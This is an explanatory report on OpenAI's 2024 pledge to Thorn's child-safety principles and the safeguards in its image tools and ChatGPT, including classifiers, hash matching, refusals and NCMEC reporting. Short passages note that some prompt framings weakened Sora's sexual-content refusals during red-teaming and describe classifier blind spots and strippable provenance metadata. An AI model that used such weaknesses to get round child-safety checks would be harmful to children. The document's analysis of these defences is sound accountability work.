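# OpenAI's April 2024 Pledge to Thorn's Safety by Design Child-Safety Principles

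## What OpenAI signed in April 2024

On 23 April 2024, OpenAI and nine other technology companies publicly committed to principles for keeping generative AI from producing or spreading sexual images of children. Two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, led the effort. Thorn, founded in 2012, builds technology for finding child sexual abuse material online and supplies it to technology companies, including OpenAI. All Tech Is Human, based in New York, runs a network of people who work on the social effects of technology. The principles follow an idea called safety by design, which holds that a company should work out how people might abuse a product while it is still building the product, instead of patching it after someone has been harmed.

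### The material and the harm

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which contains the principles, also defines the material they cover. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor, including lewd images that show no sexual act. AI-generated CSAM (AIG-CSAM) is CSAM made with the help of generative AI, from wholly synthetic pictures to real photographs with generated elements added. Child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) is a wider category, and much of it is text. It includes sexualised images and audio of children, grooming and sexual-extortion messages, requests and advertisements for CSAM, and writing that promotes sexual interest in children. This wider category matters for OpenAI because ChatGPT's written answers can be CSEM even though they cannot be CSAM under Thorn's definition.

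The people who deal with this material were already short of capacity. Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse, contained over 88 million files in 2022 and over 100 million in 2023. Analysts and police search such files for clues to a child's identity. The first harm Thorn lists is that photorealistic synthetic images make that search harder. The second is direct harm to children. Offenders use generative AI to sexualise ordinary photographs of children and to make new abuse images of children who have already been abused. They also use it to scale up grooming and extortion, and some children use it to bully others.

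The third harm Thorn describes is that more synthetic material desensitises people and increases demand for CSAM. The evidence here is thinner, because Thorn links such material to hands-on offending by citing a qualitative study of print media coverage, a weak base for a causal claim. On its web page about the principles, Thorn (2024) instead says that such material lowers the social and technical barriers to sexualising minors. The fourth harm is that language models can give abusers advice on coercion, destroying evidence and keeping a victim silent. In 2024 Thorn judged the amount of AIG-CSAM in circulation to be small but growing.

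### How a model becomes able to produce it

An image model learns from an enormous collection of captioned pictures, usually taken from the open web. If the collection contains abuse images, the model can learn to reproduce them. This was mostly a suspicion for years, until Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, examined LAION-5B, a public dataset, parts of which were used to train the popular Stable Diffusion image models.

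David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared the digital fingerprints of images with those of known CSAM, searched for images that closely resembled others in the set, and ran classifiers to find candidates missing from fingerprint lists. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view abuse content themselves. They reported matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

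LAION-5B held more than five billion links, of which about one in 1.5 million led to suspected CSAM. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, still took it offline. In August 2024, it released a replacement that it described as thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM (LAION, 2024).

The CSAM amounted to one image in 1.5 million. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, the Stanford report says this material likely has some influence on a model's output, but may not drastically affect it beyond the model's existing ability to combine the concepts of children and sexual activity. The report says repeated copies of the same image are a particular problem because they reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

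That ability to combine concepts, which researchers call compositional generalisation, is the second route and the harder one to block. A model trained on photographs of astronauts and photographs of horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse, even if no such picture was in its training data. Similarly, a model trained on adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce AIG-CSAM even if its training data contained no abusive images. Matching files against lists of known CSAM doesn't prevent this, because each kind of content is lawful by itself. The developer has to keep the two kinds of content apart in training, or block the combination when people use the model.

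Thorn acknowledges that researchers don't yet know exactly when models can combine concepts in this way. Testing is also difficult, because trying to generate AIG-CSAM may itself be illegal. Thorn suggests, as one option, measuring separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic depictions of children, and treating high scores on both as a warning. Eighteen months after the pledge, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) still treated compositional generalisation as a real risk and called on more companies to address it, in text as well as in images and sound.

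Thiel's figures on LAION-5B, an open-source dataset, explain why training data comes first in the principles, but they aren't evidence about the data OpenAI used.

### From working group to pledge

The nonprofits convened their working group in July 2023, before Thiel's findings came out. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, led the group, according to *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024). Some months into the group's work, Thorn's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described the paper as nearly complete and the companies' commitments as still under negotiation.

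The companies that would sign the principles helped judge what was feasible. At a panel two days after the launch, OpenAI's child-safety lead Chelsea Carlson recalled that technical experts had to point out what was possible, what was difficult and what might work instead, until the result was something everyone involved could do (transcript in Thorn, 2024). This is a sensible way to get principles that engineers can carry out, but it also gives the companies influence over how much the principles require.

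The draft that Thorn sent to the standards institute recommended that developers of both closed and open models keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. The final paper limits this measure to open-source models and calls for "best efforts". The change is relevant to OpenAI because ChatGPT runs on closed models, whose inner workings the company keeps to itself. The two texts alone do not show who wanted the change or why.

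Ten companies signed in April: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The launch announcement from Thorn (2024) omits Amazon, but OpenAI and All Tech Is Human named Amazon that day, and Thorn's later list includes all ten. An eleventh company, the image-generation firm Invoke (2024), joined on 16 July.

The list of signatories differs from the list of authors. The title page credits seven companies alongside the two nonprofits: AWS AI (Amazon's cloud division), Civitai, Hugging Face, Inflection, Metaphysic, Stability AI and Teleperformance. The authors page lists the same seven. Hugging Face and Inflection helped write the principles but do not appear among the signatories. OpenAI signed but is not named on the authors page or in the acknowledgements, which do include Anthropic. The paper mentions OpenAI mainly as an example of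 an AI developer. However, in its own post, OpenAI places itself in "the working group", and Carlson's account suggests that its staff took part in the discussions.

The paper sets out three principles, Develop, Deploy and Maintain, each with three sub-principles. It also recommends mitigations, which are much more specific. For each mitigation, Thorn estimates the likely impact, states how many organisations would have to cooperate and specifies which kinds of company it concerns. Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, report that some signatories committed to the principles alone and others to the mitigations too.

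OpenAI appears to be among the companies that committed only to the principles. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) commits to the principles but does not mention the mitigations. Companies that accepted both said so explicitly. Anthropic followed its commitment to the principles with a list of named mitigations "to ensure tangible action", and Invoke did the same.

### OpenAI's eight items beside Thorn's nine

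OpenAI reproduces Thorn's three principles in full but lists eight commitments under them, where Thorn has nine. The table gives the headings of Thorn's sub-principles and OpenAI's nearest equivalents, with the first of OpenAI's items shortened.

| Principle | Sub-principle in the paper | Item in the April 2024 post |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Responsibly source your training datasets, and safeguard them from CSAM and CSEM | Source datasets responsibly; detect and remove CSAM and CSEM; report confirmed CSAM |
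| Develop | Incorporate feedback loops and iterative stress-testing strategies in your development process | Same wording |
| Develop | Employ content provenance with adversarial misuse in mind | Deploy solutions to address adversarial misuse |
| Deploy | Safeguard your generative AI products and services from abusive content and conduct | Combat and respond to abusive content and conduct, and incorporate prevention efforts |
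| Deploy | Responsibly host your models | No equivalent |
| Deploy | Encourage developer ownership in safety by design | Same wording |
| Maintain | Prevent your services from scaling access to harmful tools | Committed to removing new AIG-CSAM generated by bad actors from our platform |
| Maintain | Invest in research and future technology solutions | Same wording |
| Maintain | Fight CSAM, AIG-CSAM and CSEM on your platforms | Same wording |

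Even where the headings match, OpenAI leaves out the paragraph Thorn puts beneath each one, and those paragraphs contain most of the obligations. Under stress-testing, for example, Thorn asks companies to run structured, consistent tests throughout development and use the findings in training. Under developer ownership, it asks them to try to include a child-safety section in the information they publish about each model.

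The training-data item is the fullest of the eight. It covers the first route to AIG-CSAM well: finding, removing and reporting abusive images. Thorn also asks companies to address a second route, the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in image, video and audio training sets, but OpenAI's item doesn't mention it. The final paper no longer recommends the corresponding mitigation to closed developers, which may partly explain the omission, though the sub-principle makes no such exception.

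Content provenance is information about where a piece of media came from, such as a watermark hidden in an image. Thorn wants it so that investigators can tell synthetic images from photographs of a real child. OpenAI's replacement for this item is only the opening words of a sentence in Thorn's own text. In the full sentence, Thorn asks companies to deploy solutions to adversarial misuse "such as considering incorporating watermarking". Without the rest of the sentence, the item has no clear connection to provenance and could equally refer to a filter on users' requests.

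Thorn asks companies to remove models built to make AIG-CSAM, and services that "nudify" pictures of children, from their platforms and search results. OpenAI's item on harmful tools instead promises to remove the resulting images, which its final item on fighting AIG-CSAM already covers. Nothing on OpenAI's list promises to remove the models or services themselves.

OpenAI's pledge omits the sub-principle on hosting, under which companies assess their own models for their potential to generate AIG-CSAM and CSEM and put mitigations in place before hosting them. The omission matters less than it might seem, because OpenAI kept the gist in the Deploy principle, which covers releasing models after training and evaluating them for child safety. The pledge still leaves out the part about hosting other developers' models and the call for clear rules against models that generate abusive content.

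On a strict reading, OpenAI promised only the eight items introduced by the words "we commit to." Other signatories published all nine. OpenAI's list also omits some of the parts of Thorn's text that are easiest to check, since an outsider can look for a watermark or a nudifying service far more easily than for a feedback loop.

The evidence better supports the other reading, that the list is a summary. OpenAI's post opens by committing to child-safety measures "as articulated in the Safety by Design principles" and ends with a link to them. Thorn, the other party to the pledge, prints all nine sub-principles in full and names OpenAI among the companies that committed to them. The odd items also look like careless condensing. Nearly every word of the harmful-tools item appears in Thorn's paragraph on that subject, but rearranged in a way that changes the meaning. It is also the only one of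 the eight items that begins with "Committed to". Much of the surrounding text also appears in Civitai's announcement, which suggests a press release written from a template.

A third possibility is that OpenAI reworded the harmful-tools item because it considered itself neither a search engine nor a company offering other developers' models to the public. Meta reproduced that sub-principle with a bracketed note that it applies only to those two groups.

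It is therefore fair to hold OpenAI to all nine. But OpenAI's own list omits provenance and the mixing of depictions of children with adult content in training data, so any argument on those two points has to rest on Thorn's text and OpenAI's reference to it.

Two other announcements show how freely companies could word the same pledge. Meta printed all nine sub-principles in full but committed to apply them only "as appropriate", a qualification OpenAI did not make. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* also gives all nine and adds a long list of specific mitigations, including separating depictions of children from adult sexual content in training data.

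### What binds a signatory

Little in the pledge is enforceable. It includes no deadline for any of the nine sub-principles, no metric for deciding whether a company has met one, no auditor and no penalty. Some of the wording in Thorn's full text is also weak. Companies should "endeavor" to publish information about their models and should consider watermarking "as technically feasible". Google's Susan Jasper called the pledge a "voluntary commitment" when she announced that her company had signed (Jasper (2024), in *An update on our child safety efforts and commitments*). One of the firmer promises, to report confirmed CSAM to the authorities, partly repeats US federal law, which already requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to report such material.

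Thorn considered outside audits but listed them under "further opportunities", a category for measures it thought were still immature or beyond the reach of smaller organisations. Thorn (2025) later described a plan to hold companies accountable by publishing what they report and relying on public pressure, while standards bodies opened the way to third-party audits and lawmakers learned what was technically feasible. A company that falls short therefore risks public embarrassment, but only if the failure becomes known.

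The pledge's only procedural duty is OpenAI's agreement "to release progress updates every year". The nonprofits had recommended that every signatory report quarterly (Portnoff, 2024, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke accepted. OpenAI and the other seven, which include all of the largest companies, agreed only to annual reports. Their first reports were to come in about April 2025, with the fourth round from Civitai and Metaphysic. OpenAI's commitment does not specify what an update must contain or whether it must address each sub-principle, so one paragraph a year would satisfy it.

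## The safeguards OpenAI describes for its image tools and ChatGPT

In its announcement of the pledge, OpenAI wrote very little about how its products protect children and named no filter, threshold or test. Chelsea Carlson wrote in the announcement that the company had built "strong guardrails and safety measures" into ChatGPT and its image generator, DALL·E. OpenAI added that it had set age restrictions for ChatGPT and was working with NCMEC and the Tech Coalition, an industry group for companies fighting online child abuse. The details come from other OpenAI documents, most of them published after the pledge, and especially from system cards, the reports on risks and safeguards that the company issues with new models.

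The products have changed almost completely since then. OpenAI withdrew DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, both older than the pledge, from its API (the interface through which developers build on its models) on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecation Reminder*. Notebookcheck gives 30 August as the date of DALL·E's final removal from ChatGPT. The replacement began in March 2025 as a feature of the GPT-4o model, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) presents it as much more capable than DALL·E. It continues as ChatGPT Images, and the newest version listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page is 2.6. OpenAI released the video generator Sora in December 2024, closed its website and app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for its API, according to *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company also dropped its plan to put video generation into ChatGPT, according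 to Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026). The remaining products are ChatGPT and its image generator.

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives the fullest account of the safeguards. It also helps explain DALL·E's safeguards, because OpenAI reused DALL·E's data-filtering methods and child-safety image classifier for Sora and drew on DALL·E's lists of blocked words. The general design remains in ChatGPT Images 2.0, for which OpenAI (2026) again describes checks on the prompt, uploaded pictures and the finished image.

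### Training data and refusals

Before training Sora, OpenAI filtered every dataset to remove the most explicit and violent material, extending the methods it had used for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. This kind of filtering therefore predates the pledge. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) adds that OpenAI removes CSAM and CSEM from its training data and reports confirmed CSAM. In the September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes classifiers that help "prevent or reduce" the use of sexual content involving minors. "Reduce" is more realistic, because any filter working at this scale misses some images. Researchers don't yet know how much a model can still learn from the images that are missed.

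The amount of adult sexual content left in the training data also matters because of compositional generalisation. In a letter to Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Rick Scott, Park (2024), OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, wrote that the company filters out sexually explicit material during training. The Sora card uses the narrower phrase "most explicit", which suggests that some sexual material stayed in. Neither document gives an amount or mentions keeping such material apart from pictures of children. Metaphysic, another signatory, told Portnoff and Simpson that it separates the two. It said that its sexual-content detection was around 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools generally did worse.

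OpenAI also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, including, Park wrote, requests for erotic content. Park cites a rule in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on model behaviour. The rule was published on 8 May 2024, two weeks after the pledge, though the training may be older. Refusal is a learned tendency, so an unusually framed request can weaken it. Outside testers examined more than 15,000 Sora generations between September and December 2024. OpenAI reported that they found some kinds of prompt weakened the safeguards against sexual content until the company added further protections.

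### Abuse images in uploads

Hash matching, the comparison of digital fingerprints that Thiel used on LAION-5B, is the most dependable way to catch material that investigators already know about. In its *CSAM guidance*, OpenAI recommends that developers use perceptual hashing, which still finds a match after someone has resized or compressed the file. OpenAI uses Thorn's Safer to match files against fingerprints from Thorn's library and from OpenAI's own child-safety team. It also checks image uploads against fingerprints from Take It Down, an NCMEC service for people who want sexual images of themselves as minors removed from the internet.

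These descriptions date from December 2024 and later, but OpenAI already had some detection in place when it signed the pledge. Park cites March 2024 testimony in which an NCMEC official acknowledged the company's efforts to detect and report child sexual exploitation.

Hash matching can't detect new images, and it doesn't cover every customer. OpenAI scans what businesses and developers send through its API, except from customers that meet what OpenAI calls "rigorous criteria" for switching the scanning off. Neither the Sora card nor the letter to the senators explains those criteria.

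OpenAI uses Thorn's CSAM classifier for images that aren't on any list, a safeguard it also first described in the Sora card. The classifier gives each image a score, and OpenAI has to choose the threshold above which it acts. Precision is the share of flagged images that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive images that are flagged. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision, so reviewers see more innocent images. Outsiders have had little basis for judging how well Thorn's tool performs. Fewer than five such classifiers are on the market, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, and their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses.

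OpenAI has since built its own classifier with help from NCMEC and published a model card for it on 16 November (OpenAI, 2026). The company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be almost twice as likely to be correct, and reviewers would see fewer innocent pictures.

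Two early testers of the classifier, the companies fal and SafetyKit, reported different measures, so their results are hard to compare. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall.

### Sexual content and apparent age

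OpenAI's moderation classifier checks both written prompts and images for sexual content involving minors, so it can catch a text-only request. The version that accepts images came out on 26 September 2024, five months after the pledge, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024).

In the Sora card, OpenAI says that this classifier detects sexual content involving minors in text, images and video, and that it also powers the free Moderation API for developers. But in its developer guidance, OpenAI says that the API's category for such content covers only text and that the API is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. OpenAI may use a fuller version internally, or may combine a general check for sexual images with a separate judgement of age. A developer who relies on the free API gets no image check specific to children. Park had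 recommended the API to the senators as a tool against all types of abuse, including CSAM, but OpenAI now tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to it.

For Sora, OpenAI built another classifier, which predicts whether a picture shows someone under 18 or the text refers to a minor. Sora refused to animate pictures of children. If a written prompt called for a child, Sora applied stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content. OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images. The company wanted it to flag only realistic children, because it allows non-sexual drawings and cartoons of children.

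| Images in the test | Number | Flagged as a child | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.4% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 99.3% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.2% |

The percentages here follow from the counts. In the card, OpenAI appears to have swapped the figures for the two groups of adults.

The classifier caught 1,555 of the 1,589 realistic children and missed 34, a recall of 97.86%. Its precision was lower, at 80.95%, because only 1,555 of its 1,921 flags were correct. Most of the 366 false alarms do little harm, since 323 were drawings or other fictitious images of children, and flagging one only denies a user a harmless cartoon.

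Precision also depends on the mix of images, and images of realistic children made up almost a third of this test. Suppose only 100 of every 10,000 uploads showed a child and the rest showed real adults. With the same error rates, the classifier would catch about 98 of the children and wrongly flag about 260 adults, so only 27% of its flags would be correct. Recall would stay the same. The published precision is therefore a poor guide to how often Sora rejected adults' pictures in practice.

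OpenAI also does not break down the test's results by age, although a 17-year-old is far harder to distinguish from an adult than a toddler is. It does not break them down by race either, though it acknowledges that models of this kind may underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups. OpenAI later loosened the rule. FutureFive New Zealand described a policy for Sora 2 that placed tighter limits on pictures that included children instead of refusing them outright.

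### Outputs, reviewers and reports

A harmless-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful picture, so OpenAI also checks the model's output. For Sora, the moderation classifier and the older DALL·E image classifier checked two frames per second, and the system withheld any video they flagged as unsafe. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes a model trained specifically to reason about content policies.

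A new layer of checks may miss most of what the earlier layers missed. In a test of nudity and suggestive content, which wasn't about children, Sora's input checks stopped 97.25% of the samples they should have blocked. Adding output checks raised the figure to 97.59%. The category had about 200 samples, so the output checks caught roughly one more.

OpenAI says its experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it. This limits how many private conversations employees read, but it also means that reviewers will not see abuse that the classifiers fail to flag unless someone reports it, for example through the online form that OpenAI announced with Sora.

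OpenAI says that it reports every instance of CSAM to NCMEC, including requests for it, and immediately bans the account. If there is evidence of ongoing abuse, employees investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report. OpenAI warns developers whose users try to make or upload such material, and it bans developers who let a pattern continue. An investigations team looks for banned people who return under new accounts.

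In November 2026, OpenAI announced a milder response to people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America, they receive a warning that explains the consequences and points to sources of help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. After repeated violations, it can close the account or report the person to the authorities.

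### An image on no hash list

If someone uploads a new abuse photograph to ChatGPT and asks for a description, the training-data filter does not apply, because the picture comes from the user. Hash matching finds nothing, because the photograph is not yet on a list of known images, so the CSAM classifier is the main defence. If the classifier's score is above the threshold, the system can block the request and send the image to a reviewer. If the reviewer confirms that it is CSAM, OpenAI bans the account and reports the image to NCMEC. OpenAI's child-safety team can also add the image's hash to its own list, so that the next copy produces a match.

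If the score is too low, two defences remain. The moderation classifier may recognise the written request as sexual, and the model may refuse to describe the photograph. But if the model refuses and no classifier flags the exchange, OpenAI's reviewers never learn of the photograph, so NCMEC would receive no report that might help identify the child.

OpenAI's November 2026 model card contains the first public figures on how often a classifier of this kind misses an image. According to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, the classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They warn that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test images resemble real ones, but they praise OpenAI for publishing the gap.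 Other makers publish no such cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better.

### Misuse in conversation

In September 2025, OpenAI described the abuse it was seeing in ChatGPT beyond direct requests for sexual images of minors. Some users uploaded CSAM and asked the model to describe it in detail. Others tried to draw the model into sexual role-play, sometimes uploading CSAM as part of the story. Users also asked for fiction that placed minors in sexual or abusive situations.

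Thorn's tools can handle the uploads, but image tools can't check a text-only story or role-play. For text, OpenAI combines checks on individual prompts, classifiers that consider context, abuse monitoring and human review. Context matters because a single message in a role-play may look innocent, while a survivor's account of abuse may contain the same words as a prohibited story. OpenAI gave no error rates for these text checks in the post, and it acknowledged that even the most advanced systems aren't foolproof.

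The post is also inconsistent about reporting. One passage says OpenAI reports and bans any user who tries to generate CSAM or CSEM, which would include some purely written material under Thorn's definition. The passage on role-play and fiction says OpenAI bans the accounts and reports them to NCMEC "when apparent CSAM is involved". Under that narrower wording, OpenAI would ban someone who writes sexual stories about children but uploads no images, but would not report them to NCMEC.

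### Blocklists, provenance and outside developers

ChatGPT can also search the web, so it could lead users to existing abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, keeps a list of web addresses where it has found CSAM. Companies can use the list to stop their products from opening or linking to those pages. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) includes the foundation's blocklists among the company's detection tools, without specifying which products use them. Like a hash list, a blocklist only covers material that someone has already found.

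Provenance tools can help investigators after abuse has happened, though they don't prevent it. OpenAI told Portnoff and Simpson that it attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, to everything its tools generate. Anyone can strip metadata from a file, and Portnoff and Simpson note that the designers of C2PA did not build it with adversarial misuse in mind. Offenders have a reason to remove the metadata, so it is least reliable on the images that matter most to the police. Sora also put a visible watermark on its videos by default, though OpenAI let paying users download copies without it. The company has internal tools for checking whether an image or video came from its products. These could still work after someone removes the metadata, but investigators would have to ask OpenAI to use them.

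Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' products. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced resources for developers. OpenAI advises them to prohibit child exploitation in their terms, match uploads against hash lists, use a classifier to detect new material and prepare to report to NCMEC. It also asks them to attach a stable, anonymised identifier to each user's requests, so that it can trace abuse to one person without cutting off the whole business. Most of this is advice, and OpenAI calls the recommendations "a starting point". It makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law.

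OpenAI offers its new classifier free to organisations it approves. These organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a nonprofit that OpenAI helped found, offers free software for both tasks.

### Adult sexual content

In December 2024, Park told the senators that OpenAI prohibited erotic content in all its tools. A blanket ban makes child protection simpler because a filter only has to decide whether an image is sexual, and can block it regardless of the person's age. If a product allows sexual images of adults, the filter must also judge age, and mistakes like the 34 missed children in the Sora test become much more serious. The model would also need to be good at producing adult sexual imagery, which is one of the two things the principles warn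 against combining.

By October 2025 OpenAI was planning some kind of exception for adults. It wrote that they would be able to verify their age to use "adult-specific features", but did not explain what the features would be or whether they would include images. It was also building a system to estimate whether each user was over 18, which would default to the under-18 version of ChatGPT when the user's age was uncertain. Age checks can keep children away from adult material, but they don't limit what a verified adult asks a model to create.

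In its more recent card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, OpenAI says that convincing sexual deepfakes of real people violate its policies. That rule doesn't address written erotica or establish whether OpenAI allows sexual images of invented adults, so it is unclear whether the blanket ban that Park described still applies to either.

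## What OpenAI has reported since the pledge

OpenAI has reported on its own work under the nine sub-principles once, in the first annual progress report that Portnoff and Simpson compiled for Thorn. The report covers April 2024 to April 2025, and Thorn published it on 21 October 2025. OpenAI also publishes half-yearly counts of what it sends to NCMEC, and in April 2026 it released policy proposals called the Child Safety Blueprint.

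### How Thorn collected the answers

A company that already published a relevant transparency report could have Thorn link to it. Other companies filled in a survey about the steps they had taken and any figures on the results, and Thorn interviewed some of them afterwards. Companies that answered the survey could choose to have Thorn compare their answers with their commitments on all nine sub-principles, only some, or none. Thorn printed the results under the heading "Not Yet Implemented".

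Portnoff and Simpson write that Thorn "has not independently confirmed, investigated or audited" any of the information. Thorn also relied on this information for the gap lists, which compare what each company said it did with what it had promised. A company that overstated its safeguards would therefore have received a shorter list.

| Companies | How they reported | Figures on results in Thorn's report | Published gap list |
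|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic, Mistral AI | Survey | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google | Survey and link to their own report | Yes | No |
| Meta, OpenAI | Survey | No | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Link to their own report | No | No |

The quarterly reports from Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke were sometimes unflattering. In October 2024, Civitai and Metaphysic both reported no progress since July, according to Thorn's summaries. Civitai cited other priorities, and Metaphysic said it was raising money. OpenAI's answers a year later contain no similar admission.

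### OpenAI's nine answers

OpenAI answered under all nine headings, including those its April 2024 list had omitted or shortened. This is further reason to hold the company to Thorn's full text.

OpenAI's longest answer, by far, concerns abusive content in its products. It covers uploads, prompts, outputs and user reports across ChatGPT, the API and business accounts. OpenAI describes most of the tools elsewhere, but some details are new. It says that a person reviews every flagged image and video, even those that match a known fingerprint, to reduce the burden on law enforcement. It scans prompts for signs of grooming and restricts edits to pictures of minors. A separate tool for text-based crimes picks out cases for closer review before OpenAI reports them to NCMEC. OpenAI therefore seems to report at least some purely written offences, which its September 2025 post left unclear.

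OpenAI reported fully on detection but said less about prevention, which the same sub-principle also requires. Anthropic, Civitai, Invoke and Meta told Thorn that they show warnings or sources of help to people who seek abuse material. OpenAI listed nothing similar and did not announce its ChatGPT warnings until November 2026.

OpenAI was also fairly specific about its work against harmful tools, a duty that its own list had left out. It said that ChatGPT's search function uses the Internet Watch Foundation's list of web addresses. It also said that it had investigated sites that "nudify" pictures of children, and that it keeps lists of allowed and blocked sites so that search does not return them. It did not say how many sites it blocks or when it started.

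OpenAI's answers on provenance, research and stress-testing are more mixed. On provenance, it cited its C2PA metadata and internal tools and said it was still working on methods that hold up against deliberate misuse. It also mentioned its support for the NO FAKES Act, but that US bill covers unauthorised digital replicas of people and has little to do with helping investigators tell synthetic pictures from photographs.

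On research, OpenAI said that it monitors public sources and the dark web for signs of how people abuse its products, and that it tests its detection tools on relevant datasets "to ensure necessary recall". It did not disclose what recall it considers necessary or whether the tools achieve it. OpenAI also gave no figure for its investment, while Civitai reported about a quarter of its development time and Invoke reported $244,000.

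OpenAI also told Thorn that it had joined Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme in which companies exchange signals about predatory accounts. In November 2026, more than a year after Thorn published that answer, Newsroom America reported that OpenAI "has begun participating" in Lantern. Both statements can be true, because a company can join before it shares anything, but readers of the 2025 report could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI was already exchanging signals.

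OpenAI described an approach to stress-testing that covers its image, video, audio and text models. It named post-training, safety models and red-teaming, which means deliberately testing a model for harmful behaviour so that the developer can fix it. Only red-teaming is clearly a test, since post-training and safety models are mainly ways of making a model safer. OpenAI gave no schedule or results and did not explain how it uses its findings in training. Meta told Thorn that the legal ban on creating CSAM limits its testing.

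Under the last heading, fighting CSAM across its platforms, OpenAI mostly referred back to its long answer on products. It added that it belongs to the Tech Coalition and the Beneficial AI for Children Coalition, which focuses on children's cognitive and emotional well-being. Anthropic and Meta said under this heading that they mark AI-generated material in their reports to NCMEC, which can help police decide whether there is a real child to find. OpenAI did not say whether it does the same.

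OpenAI's remaining three answers give very little detail. On training data, OpenAI wrote one sentence, stating that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces the processing of personal data. The second half is about privacy. OpenAI did not name a method, mention reporting what it finds, or address the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content. Google, by contrast, said it had found CSAM while preparing training datasets in 2025 and had reported it to NCMEC. Anthropic said it was still setting up hash matching for its training data.

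On hosting, OpenAI said only that it hosts no third-party models. It did not address the sub-principle's other requirement, that companies assess their own models before hosting them. Anthropic addressed both requirements and said it had assessed all its newly hosted models. OpenAI's answer on stress-testing partly fills this gap, but it doesn't establish whether the tests took place before release.

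OpenAI's answer on developer ownership is the weakest of the nine. OpenAI said it encourages it through "close collaboration and communication with its product team". Under the sub-principle, companies should include a child-safety section in the information they publish about each model and support the wider community of developers. OpenAI mentioned neither and seems to have taken "developer" to mean its own staff.

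These thin answers probably understate what OpenAI was doing. The Sora System Card, published within the reporting period, covers training data, outside testing and child safety, so OpenAI could have cited it under all three headings. OpenAI cited it only in a footnote to the answer on products, for the test results of the classifier that recognises minors.

### What other signatories disclosed

That footnote is the closest OpenAI's nine answers come to a measurement. None of them includes impact metrics or a "Not Yet Implemented" list, and the last one ends by mentioning the two memberships.

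Other companies' figures vary in usefulness. Anthropic detected 859 instances of CSAM in material that users submitted and reported all of them to NCMEC. Google wrote more than 19,000 adversarial prompts and evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024, which shows the scale of its testing but not how many responses were abusive. Civitai came closer to measuring abusive output. It counted 338,292 prompts that violated its rules on child exploitation, and its reviewers confirmed 191 generated images or videos as AIG-CSAM. The second number is a minimum, because Civitai said the models that scan its outputs are only 75% to 80% accurate.

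Civitai also accepted that it had many gaps. It had not started matching uploads against verified lists of known CSAM, and it was not assessing new models before hosting them. Mistral AI's gaps included having no child-safety section in its model cards and no check for abusive outputs in its cloud product.

The absence of such a list for OpenAI doesn't mean that it had no gaps. When Thorn compared a company's answers with its commitments and found nothing missing, Portnoff and Simpson wrote that they did "not see a gap", but they made no such statement about OpenAI.

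OpenAI's most likely gap seems to be in provenance. Thorn reported that none of the four companies that accepted its analysis had assessed its provenance tools against deliberate misuse and improved them accordingly. This included Metaphysic, even though it applied C2PA by default. OpenAI also relies on C2PA. Its internal tools may make up for some of the weakness, but it gave Thorn no evidence of how well they work.

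### Reports to NCMEC

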